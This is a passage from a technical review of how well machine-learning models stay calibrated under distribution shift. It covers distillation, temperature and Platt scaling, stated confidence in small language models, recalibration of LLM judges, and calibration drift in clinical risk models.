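Medina and colleagues describe two earlier studies that come closer to this test. Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that distillation with mixup can improve calibration on corrupted data. *ShiftKD*, a 2025 benchmark, compared more than thirty distillation methods under two kinds of shift, and all of them got substantially worse. Medina and colleagues don't say whether the student in either study kept its calibration as well as its teacher on the same images.

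### Teachers trained to be less certain

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, change both the teacher and the targets it gives the student. They first fine-tune the teacher, a BERT model, with a loss that rewards spread-out probabilities on difficult examples. When the teacher still gets a training example wrong, they move some probability from its wrong top choice to the correct class. With their settings, if the teacher gives the wrong class 0.70 and the correct one 0.20, the student's targets become 0.35 and 0.55.

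The paper claims that this makes students better calibrated under shift, but its results do not support the claim. On in-distribution test data, the new method had a higher ECE than all three of the other distillation methods it was compared with, on all five text datasets:

| Dataset | Number of classes | ECE, other methods | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 77 | 3.9 to 7.6 | 35.9 |
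| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 150 | 2.1 to 6.6 | 39.4 |
| TREC, question types | 6 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 18.2 |
| MASSIVE, requests to an assistant | 60 | 5.9 to 8.0 | 10.1 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 0.9 to 4.7 | 6.1 |

The students had become strongly underconfident. Kim, Kim and colleagues argue that this is safer than overconfidence. They emphasise the ECE on wrong predictions alone, which was usually much lower than with the other methods. But accuracy among wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this ECE is just the mean confidence in them, and any method that lowers all confidences will improve it.

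Better evidence is that, on the banking questions, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation. Lowering every confidence in the same way could not produce this gain, so the student may have learned to be less confident in answers that are more likely to be wrong. A developer could combine this with recalibration.

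For the shift test, the researchers trained on banking questions and then tested on texts from the other datasets. On CLINC150 and MASSIVE, the student's uncertainty separated the unfamiliar texts from banking questions slightly better than the best competing method did. This measures how well the student detects unfamiliar inputs, not how well it is calibrated on them. Kim, Kim and colleagues leave tests on real-world shift to future work. Anyone running those tests would first have to recalibrate the underconfident students on in-distribution data, because a shift can lower the students' raw ECE.

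### Guarantees relative to the large model

Reliability diagrams of a teacher and its student in the thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) show that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration. Huang proposes giving the small model a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is built to contain the large model's distribution with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

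The method relies on conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out examples. Each example's score measures how far the small model's output is from its target. With 99 held-out examples and a desired coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every possible target whose score is at or below that threshold. A weak small model has large scores, so its sets are wide and may be uninformative.

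The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same source, so it does not extend to shifted data. The guarantee also concerns agreement with the large model. If that model is overconfident, the set may contain its overconfident probabilities and still meet the guarantee.

Huang also considers a cascade, in which the small model answers some inputs and passes the rest to the large one. The simplest rule passes on every input for which the small model's confidence is below a threshold. If a shift made the small model more overconfident, this rule would pass on fewer of the inputs it gets wrong. Huang instead has the small model answer the inputs on which a statistical test indicates that it will agree with the large one.

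### Student agents

A language-model agent plans, calls software tools and acts over many steps, each dependent on the ones before. Lin and colleagues show that calibration at each step does not ensure calibration for the whole task. Their formal analysis includes a calibration-transfer gap under distillation, meaning that a student agent may not inherit its teacher's calibration.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy at each step can become large over a task. Suppose a teacher has a confidence of 0.98 at each of ten steps and is right 98% of the time. A student copies that confidence but is right only 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and one error ruins the task, both agents' confidences imply an 82% chance of success. The teacher does succeed 82% of the time, but the student succeeds only 60% of the time, so its 3-point gap per step becomes a 22-point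 gap over the task.

Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that their errors were linked across steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, so a student could seem as well calibrated as its teacher on average but be less reliable near the end.

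A student agent can also cause its own data shift. If it makes a mistake its teacher would have avoided, its next input may describe a situation that is rare in the teacher's recorded runs. A student trained only on those runs has had little training in how to act in such situations or in matching the teacher's confidence there. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run teacher and student on the same tasks and compare their calibration at each step, including in situations only the student reaches.

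## Temperature scaling and other recalibration under shift

Recalibration changes a trained model's confidence but not its weights, so it takes far less computation than retraining. It needs held-out examples, and developers often have only examples from the same source as their training data. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, a temperature fitted on in-distribution data removed only part of the overconfidence under shift. Lehmann and colleagues found that satellite encoders recalibrated this way still had a mean ECE of 0.40 under heavy cloud. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes the same weakness in recalibration methods for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

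### Why the best temperature changes with the data

The fitted temperature T minimises NLL on the held-out examples. *PseudoCal* (2023) points out that correct predictions push T down, which raises their confidence, while wrong predictions push T up.

With two classes, the best balance is easy to calculate. Suppose the raw score of the predicted class leads by the same margin ℓ on every input, and the model's accuracy is a. NLL is lowest when the confidence equals a, which gives

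$$T = \frac{\ell}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

In a two-class model, a lead of 3 between the logits gives a raw confidence of 0.95. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best temperature is 1.37. If a shift lowers accuracy to 70% and the lead stays at 3, the best temperature rises to 3.54. At 70% accuracy, the original temperature of 1.37 would still be right only if the lead shrank to 1.16.

Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures for BERT and RoBERTa on both the in-distribution and the shifted text datasets. They then applied only the in-distribution temperature to the shifted data, as a developer without labels for that data would have to. ECE is in percentage points.

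| Model | Shift | Best T, in-distribution | Best T, shifted | Shifted ECE, uncorrected | Shifted ECE, in-distribution T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.03 | 3.61 |
| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.51 | 7.15 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.62 | 12.83 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.39 | 2.79 | 9.55 | 7.86 |
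| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 1.10 | 2.77 | 11.93 | 11.22 |

On MNLI, the best temperature changed little, and the temperature fitted on in-distribution data removed about half of BERT's ECE and 60% of RoBERTa's. On HellaSWAG, the in-distribution temperature had almost no effect. BERT was already well calibrated on SWAG, so its fitted temperature of 0.99 left the scores nearly unchanged.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to the degree of shift, but loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the best temperature. On MNLI, BERT lost 17 points of accuracy and its best temperature barely changed. On tweets, it lost only 3 points, but its best temperature more than doubled. The best temperature depends on how far confidence exceeds accuracy, and the model can become overconfident without making many more mistakes.

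Temperature scaling also raised the in-distribution ECE of every model trained with label smoothing, for example from 7.1 to 8.4 points for BERT on SNLI. This is surprising because these models were probably underconfident, so a temperature below 1 should have helped. The fitting may have used the smoothed targets instead of the true labels, which would favour confidence that is too low.

### Recalibrating an underconfident model

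In the earlier example of the gap identity, a shift took a model from 9 points underconfident to 2 points underconfident. Recalibrating the model on in-distribution data before the shift removes the initial 9-point gap, so the same shift makes it about 7 points overconfident.

The exact figure depends on the starting values, because a new temperature also changes how far confidence falls. For example, if accuracy starts at 85%, there are two classes, and every prediction has the same confidence, the fitted temperature is 0.66.

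| | Accuracy (%) | Confidence, uncorrected (%) | Gap | Confidence, recalibrated (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data | 85 | 76 | −9 | 85 | 0 |
| Shifted data | 75 | 73 | −2 | 81.7 | +6.7 |

Recalibration lowers ECE from 9 points to zero on in-distribution data and raises it from 2 to 6.7 on shifted data.

Hekler and colleagues observed this in recent image networks. They fitted the corrections on a tenth of the standard ImageNet test images and tested them on the rest. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, while the older ViT improved only from 0.038 to 0.021. But for EVA, another recent network, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

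The results on natural shifts were similar. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, but raised its ECE on the much harder ImageNet-A. It raised EVA's ECE on both. ResNet and ViT, from the older group, still benefited on both, though less on ImageNet-A. Recalibration raises an underconfident network's confidence and lowers an overconfident one's, so when a shift causes overconfidence, only lowering confidence is a change in the right direction.

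More flexible corrections did not solve the problem. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. Both did better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet images, but their lead shrank as corruption increased. For ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling beat both. It was also among the most reliable methods on the medical datasets, perhaps because it fits only one number, which makes it harder to overfit to a small held-out set.

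### Why recalibration cannot improve the ranking

In selective prediction at a fixed rejection rate, only the order of the confidences matters, and many recalibration methods cannot change it.

If a correction g always gives a higher output for a higher input, the answers with an original confidence of at least 0.8 are exactly those with a corrected confidence of at least g(0.8). The error rate among accepted answers is therefore the same with either threshold.

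Temperature scaling of a single stated confidence keeps inputs in the same order of confidence. With three or more classes, temperature scaling uses all the raw scores, so it can change that order. For example, an input with scores (2, 1, −10) has a confidence of 0.73, and one with scores (2, 0, 0) has 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the order reverses, with 0.62 for the first and 0.58 for the second. This reordering can help or harm, but the temperature is not chosen to improve the order.

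Jianru Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tests the limits of recalibration on eleven language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. For each task, Shen fitted the recalibration methods on 200 questions and tested them on the rest.

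Besides temperature scaling, Shen used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the confidence by a slope a and adds a constant b:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ln(c/(1-c)) + b)}}$$

Platt scaling of the smallest Qwen model's stated confidence reduced its ECE on ARC from 49.7 points to 2.2, but the confidence still barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

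High accuracy did not ensure that a model's confidence ranked its answers usefully either. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89% of ARC questions correctly, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers only 51% of the time. The largest Qwen model had the best figure in the study, 66%, also on ARC.

Shen also tested whether a confidence threshold from one task would work on another. On ARC, each threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. On TruthfulQA, the error rate with the same thresholds exceeded 20% for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

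A separate temperature for each task cut the excess for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 12.6 to 0.9 points, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions, down from 99%. The excess for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed at about 30 points. Llama's stated confidence on TruthfulQA barely distinguished right from wrong answers, so rescaling it could not help.

### The floor for stated confidence

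Temperature scaling has another limit when a model states a single confidence. It divides the log-odds by T, and a confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds. Dividing them by a positive number leaves them positive, so the corrected confidence stays above 0.5 at any temperature. If every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below it, then

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;>\; 0.5 - \text{accuracy}$$

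When a classifier has raw scores for K classes, raising the temperature T makes its probabilities more equal, so its confidence can fall toward 1/K. BERT chooses among four continuations on HellaSWAG, so temperature scaling could lower its confidence toward 25%. If a language model outputs only a 90% confidence in one of four options, scaling cannot lower that number below 50%, because the other three options have no probabilities of their own.

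Accuracy was below 50% in nine of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task. In eight of those nine, the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value the search allowed. Here are four of the eight, with values in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Floor | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4 | 27.6 | 63.1 | 28.3 | 6.0 |
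| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8 | 25.2 | 53.9 | 25.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5 | 24.5 | 68.7 | 26.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9 | 7.1 | 41.2 | 10.1 | 11.6 |

The paper reports that all eight came within one point of the floor, but its figures show three of them 1.5 to 3 points above it. The search limit may explain part of the gap, because T = 100 lowers a stated confidence of 0.999 only to 0.517.

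Platt scaling can output probabilities below 0.5 because the constant b can be negative. It had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, although the paper claims it did in all of them. Temperature scaling was better in six, usually by about a point or less.

The eight combinations at the search limit come from five models, all with at most 3 billion parameters. The floor mostly didn't affect larger models because they answered more than half of the questions correctly. It would affect them too if a shift lowered their accuracy below 50% while their stated confidence stayed high.

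Even for models above the floor, no common temperature worked well. The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Over the 14 model-task combinations whose best temperature did not reach the search limit, one shared temperature gave a mean ECE of 15.7 points, and one temperature per task gave 15.5. Fitting a separate temperature for each model on each task lowered the mean ECE to 7.2 points.

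### Adding unrelated images

A developer who expects a shift can fit a more cautious temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues did this by adding photographs of textures to the held-out images. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks, so the target for each texture was an equal probability for every class.

In the two-class example, suppose there are 1,000 held-out images, the model is right on 90% of them, and its lead is always 3. Adding 100 textures with the same lead and a target of 0.5 raises the best temperature from 1.37 to 1.63, which lowers confidence on in-distribution images from 0.90 to 0.86. If a shift then reduces accuracy to 80% but leaves the lead unchanged, the model is overconfident by 6 points instead of 10. However, it is now almost 4 points underconfident on in-distribution images.

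For single networks, corrections fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. This held for ordinary photographs and for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. It also held for fine-tuned pretrained networks, so pretrained networks still benefited from recalibration. On five tasks, though, calibration under shift traded off against in-distribution calibration.

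Roschewitz and colleagues used about one texture for every ten held-out images. They chose this ratio by comparing different amounts on their own tasks. The best amount varied, so another task may need a different ratio.

The researchers also tested energy-based scaling, which sets a separate temperature for each image. It summarises an image's raw scores in one number, the energy, then compares this with the energies of correctly classified images and with those of misclassified and unrelated ones. An image gets a higher temperature if its energy is more typical of the second group.

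Energy-based scaling, unlike ordinary temperature scaling, normally uses unrelated images. When both methods used the same texture images, temperature scaling was at least as good. Differences among the recalibration methods that used textures were not statistically significant. Most of energy-based scaling's advantage therefore came from the added images rather than the separate temperatures.

Density-aware calibration also adjusts the temperature for each image, using the distance between its features and those of known examples. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many other tasks.

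Chakraborty and colleagues instead set the temperature by how an input's confidence ranks among other inputs. They argue that this rank changes less under shift than the confidence itself. Their argument depends on the shift roughly preserving the order of the confidences.

### Recalibrating ensembles

Adding textures often worsened ensembles' calibration under shift, and it harmed their in-distribution calibration even more. Averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree, so adding textures probably lowered it too much.

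For ensembles, calibration also depended on whether temperature scaling came before or after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues tested both orders on ensembles of three networks. Scaling each network before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data, but scaling the averaged predictions gave a lower ECE on in-distribution data in five of the eight tasks.

This may be because averaging calibrated networks can make the ensemble underconfident. Suppose three networks are each calibrated, with an accuracy and a mean confidence of 80%. The highest average probability for an input can't exceed the average of the three networks' highest probabilities, so the ensemble's mean confidence is at most 80%. If averaging raises accuracy to 84%, the ensemble is at least 4 points underconfident. A shift then has to raise confidence relative to accuracy by more than that before the ensemble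 becomes overconfident. Scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence, which improves calibration on in-distribution data but leaves no margin for a shift.

The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks whose members were scaled separately, without textures.

### Using unlabelled data from the new source

A hospital may have thousands of new scans before a physician has labelled any of them. The scans show how the inputs have changed, but not how often the model is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that unlabelled data cannot guarantee calibration without a further assumption.

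The proof uses two possible worlds in which all the new inputs are identical. Of the predictions, 25% are right in one world and 75% in the other. A recalibration method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must assign the same confidence in both. That confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

The usual assumption is covariate shift, under which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that ordinary temperature scaling makes no use of the new inputs and assumes that the old correction still works. Several other methods give each old labelled example a weight and fit the temperature to the weighted examples. The weight w(x) is how much more common an input x is in the new data than in the old. For any loss,

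$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\cdot\text{loss}]$$

In the earlier example where group B grows from half of the data to 90%, the weights are 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. With accuracies of 90% on A and 70% on B, the weighted accuracy on the old data is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is the accuracy on the new mix. A temperature fitted with these weights lowers the first model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.72 without new labels. But the model still gives both groups the same confidence, so the correction would fail if the mix changed again.

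*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies such weights to both Platt and temperature scaling. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also uses them but warns that they may be unbounded. An input that is common in the new data but almost absent from the old gets a huge weight, so a few such examples can determine the temperature. Reweighting cannot represent an input that never occurs in the old data.

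### A test of weighted recalibration

Afrin and Shihab tested weighting on judges, which are language models that output the probability that another model's answer is correct. The researchers first created artificial shifts from the judges' records so that they would know the true weights. The table gives Brier scores after Platt scaling.

| Artificial shift | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
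|---|---|---|---|
| Strong change in inputs | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild change in inputs | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Reversed relation between stated probability and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

As expected, weighting helped when the inputs changed strongly, made no difference when ordinary Platt scaling could already fit the data, and could not correct for a change in how predicted probability related to correctness.

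The weighted correction then gave no benefit on real changes of task, such as from mathematics questions to summaries. To estimate the weights, Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to distinguish one task's questions from another's. In at least half of the cases it separated them perfectly, so no old questions resembled the new ones by this measure. After they capped the largest weights, the remaining ones were nearly equal, and the weighted and ordinary corrections both had a Brier score of 0.362.

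One correction for label shift estimates the new share of correct answers from the judges' unlabelled scores. It improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on an artificial label shift, but on the real changes of task it gave a worse score than no correction in 49% of cases.

### Learning from several domains

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can learn how the best temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, do this in three steps:

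1. They fit a separate temperature on each known domain.
2. They fit a linear function that predicts a domain's temperature from the network's features for its images.
3. For a new image, they compute the features, predict a temperature and apply it.

The method needs no domain label for a new image. Yu and colleagues compared it with a single temperature fitted on all the known domains together. The table shows mean ECE, in percentage points, on domains not used in fitting.

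| Images | Network | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Cells under a microscope | ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmarks | ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The gain was largest for the cell images, where the new domains were other runs of the same kind of experiment. ViT-Base was already better calibrated on the corrupted images, so it had little room to improve.

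The ImageNet test was also easy, because the method only had to estimate temperatures between ones it had already fitted. The known domains were the clean images and those with corruption severities 1 and 5, and the new domains had severities 2 to 4.

Yu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in a new domain. The bound grows with the distance between that domain and the closest mixture of known domains. Data from 20 hospitals may therefore help at a 21st with similar scanners and patients, but the bound guarantees little if the new hospital is very different. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several domains that reflect future shifts.

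### Sixteen labels from the new task

Afrin and Shihab also compared corrections learned on other tasks with corrections fitted on a few labels from the new one. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters graded answers on eight tasks, giving 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task. The corrections from a single old task used 24 labelled answers. The last column shows how often a correction worsened the Brier score of the judge's probabilities.

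| Correction | Labelled answers from | ECE (points) | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.3 | – |
| Temperature | One old task | 28.1 | 13% |
| Platt | One old task | 37.1 | 34% |
| Temperature | All tasks except the new one | 27.1 | 17% |
| Temperature | New task, 16 answers | 25.4 | 9% |
| Platt | New task, 16 answers | 25.7 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than 24 from an old one. But the differences among the temperature methods are uncertain because the study covers only eight judges and eight tasks. All the ECEs are probably too high, since each test used only 24 answers.

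Platt scaling transferred much worse than temperature scaling, although it usually did better in Shen's study, where the fitting and test questions came from the same task. A likely reason is that its constant b, which lets it go below the temperature floor, also depends on how accurate the answers were on the old task. In a fifth of the fits from one old task, the slope was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability, close to the old task's accuracy. That probability can be badly wrong on a new task.

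Corrections transferred from another task hurt stronger judges more. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 without correction, compared with 0.414 for the original eight. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened their score by 0.018, while fitting it on 16 new answers improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 without correction. The transferred correction worsened its score by 0.052, and the new one improved it by the same amount. This pattern is only suggestive, because it includes a single frontier model and the judges differ in more than size.

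A developer who uses the new labels only to check whether accuracy has changed can wrongly keep the old correction, as Afrin and Shihab show. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and half 0.75, and these probabilities are right on the old task. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct on the new task, accuracy is still 50%, but every probability is wrong by 50 percentage points.

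In their data, the difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to the harm from transferred Platt scaling, with a correlation of 0.25 and an uncertainty range that included zero. They also built a statistical test that flags a transferred correction only when its calibration error must be above 10 points. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, the test flagged 13% of the corrections with errors above 10 points.

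## Calibration drift in deployed clinical models

Hospitals use risk models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop an infection or need a bed. Most are small task models trained on past patient records. Their data shift as patients, treatments and record-keeping change, and the resulting loss of calibration is called calibration drift. Hospitals also record what happens to each patient, so researchers can track the drift for years.

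These models predict the probability of one event, such as death, rather than their confidence in the more likely answer. A model overpredicts if its mean predicted risk is above the share of patients who have the event. When the event is rare, a model that overpredicts is underconfident. For example, if a model gives patients a 10% risk and 7% of them fall ill, its confidence in "no illness" is 90%, but it is right 93% of the time.

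Clinical studies measure ranking separately from calibration, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) studied seven types of model that predict which hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during their stay. The researchers trained each model on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested it on admissions from the next nine years.

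All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overpredict that risk. The overprediction grew from year to year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

A model can lose calibration and still rank patients as well as before, because an event may become rarer without changing the order of the patients' risks. Suppose better care cuts every patient's odds of kidney injury by a third. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 6.9%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of 22.2%. The second patient is still at higher risk, but both predictions are too high. In the veterans' data, changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overprediction. Changes in how the predictors related to injury coincided with differences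 in drift between the models.

*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison for models predicting death within 30 days. The models were trained on admissions from 2006 and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Only the neural network stayed calibrated. This time, the drift in the other models followed changes in the mix of patients, not in the death rate.

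These results fit the earlier example of two groups with the same confidence, since a neural network can tell more groups of patients apart than a simple regression can. But this flexibility can't be the whole explanation. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis reports that a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting deaths, even though the penalty doesn't let a regression represent more groups.

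The order is reversed in other data. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions that measured the calibration slope, which is the slope a in Platt scaling. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. On later data, logistic regression had a slope of about 1, while random forests and another tree-based method had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The difference is small. With a slope of 0.9 and no other error, the true risk is 6.6% when the predicted risk is 5%, and 77.7% when the predicted risk is 80%.

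### Changes in patients, coding and workflow

Shift benchmarks usually change one thing and keep the labels fixed, but hospital data change in several ways at once, some of them unrelated to patients' health. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that predictive performance had been declining slightly and then fell sharply after the switch. The study measured performance with AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks patients by risk, so new codes can damage ranking as well as calibration.

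Changes in how staff produce the data may harm calibration more than changes in the patient population. In the deployed systems covered by *Validation is not enough*, calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking. The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available than with patients' demographics or the frequency of the outcome. A hospital that checks only AUC could therefore miss the problem for a long time. These are associations, and new workflows often arrive with new treatments or patients, which makes their effects hard to separate.

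Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts and make it look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and its alerts lead to treatment that prevents a third of the cases. Only 20 patients fall ill, so the model seems to overpredict by 10 percentage points. Davis and her colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models on old records, where the predictions could not affect patients' care. Their studies therefore only simulate deployment and cannot show how doctors would have responded.

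Drift does not always change decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found signs of calibration drift in models for delirium and sepsis, but no loss of clinical usefulness, measured by weighing correct alerts against false ones. If few patients have risks near the threshold for treatment, a modest error in the probabilities alters few decisions.

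### How often to retrain

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten updating schedules at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model predicts whether a child will be admitted, using information available when a nurse first assesses the child. It combines up to four small models and can also use features that a pretrained language model extracts from the nurse's notes. The records cover 409,307 visits. The simulation used the first year of records only for training and validation, then ran through the next five years.

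The researchers measured calibration by adding up the predicted probabilities and comparing the total with the actual number of admissions. For example, three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 expected admissions. The table gives averages over the five years.

| Retraining | AUC | Error (beds per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 |
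| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The model retrained every three years ranked patients as well as the one retrained weekly, but its bed error was more than twice as large.

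These errors are smaller than they should be under the paper's definition, which averages the absolute daily errors. With 187 visits a day and the weekly model's Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated model would be off by about 3.7 beds on an average day by chance, if admissions are independent. The researchers probably averaged the signed errors within each week first, so that chance errors on different days partly cancelled. If so, the figures measure systematic over- or underprediction better than they would under the stated definition.

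Without retraining, AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6, which is more than a quarter of daily admissions. With weekly retraining, the bed error fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

Most of the change came after January 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia. A classifier trained to distinguish visits after that date from first-year visits had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the inputs had changed greatly. The relation between admission and several inputs, including triage priority and the child's main complaint, also changed.

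The admission rate rose from about 19.5% in the first year to 20.9% in early 2024, which amounts to fewer than 3 extra beds a day, so most of the 10.6-bed error must come from the other changes. The old model predicted too few admissions, whereas the veterans' models predicted too many kidney injuries. Drift can therefore go in either direction, and a developer who doesn't know which to expect can't correct for it in advance by shifting every prediction.

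Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. They found no significant difference in bed error between weekly and monthly retraining. Their test for differences could not prove the schedules equivalent, but the measured gap was only 0.16 beds a day. Retraining every two months or less often was significantly worse.

Longer retraining intervals did not always give larger errors. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years slightly better than yearly. The timing of an update relative to a sudden change probably mattered too. This supports the kidney-injury study's advice to update when drift is rapid instead of relying on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule. Even with weekly retraining, errors were larger in periods when the number of visits fluctuated more.

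Frequent retraining suits the Perth hospital because it has about 1,150 admissions a month to learn from and knows each outcome soon after the visit. Labels for a model of 30-day mortality take a month to arrive. When there are few new outcomes, a full refit may do more harm than good. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that routine updating could add variability and that a more recent model was not necessarily better.

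When the error was mostly the same across patients, correcting only the intercept worked more reliably than refitting the whole model. An intercept correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction. In the kidney example, where every patient's odds fell by a third, the constant is ln(2/3), or about −0.41, and it corrects both predictions exactly. An intercept correction cannot fix a change in how individual predictors relate to the outcome.

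*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* proposes that each hospital using an intensive-care model fit Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of its own admissions, check calibration every quarter and refit the scaling when the error exceeds a set tolerance. The researchers have not tested this schedule. Their models had calibration slopes of 2.8 to 3.5 even after local adaptation, so the models needed recalibration before any drift began.

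### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, a health-record software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC, a measure of discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk), was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. The researchers concluded that the model had "poor discrimination and calibration". Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

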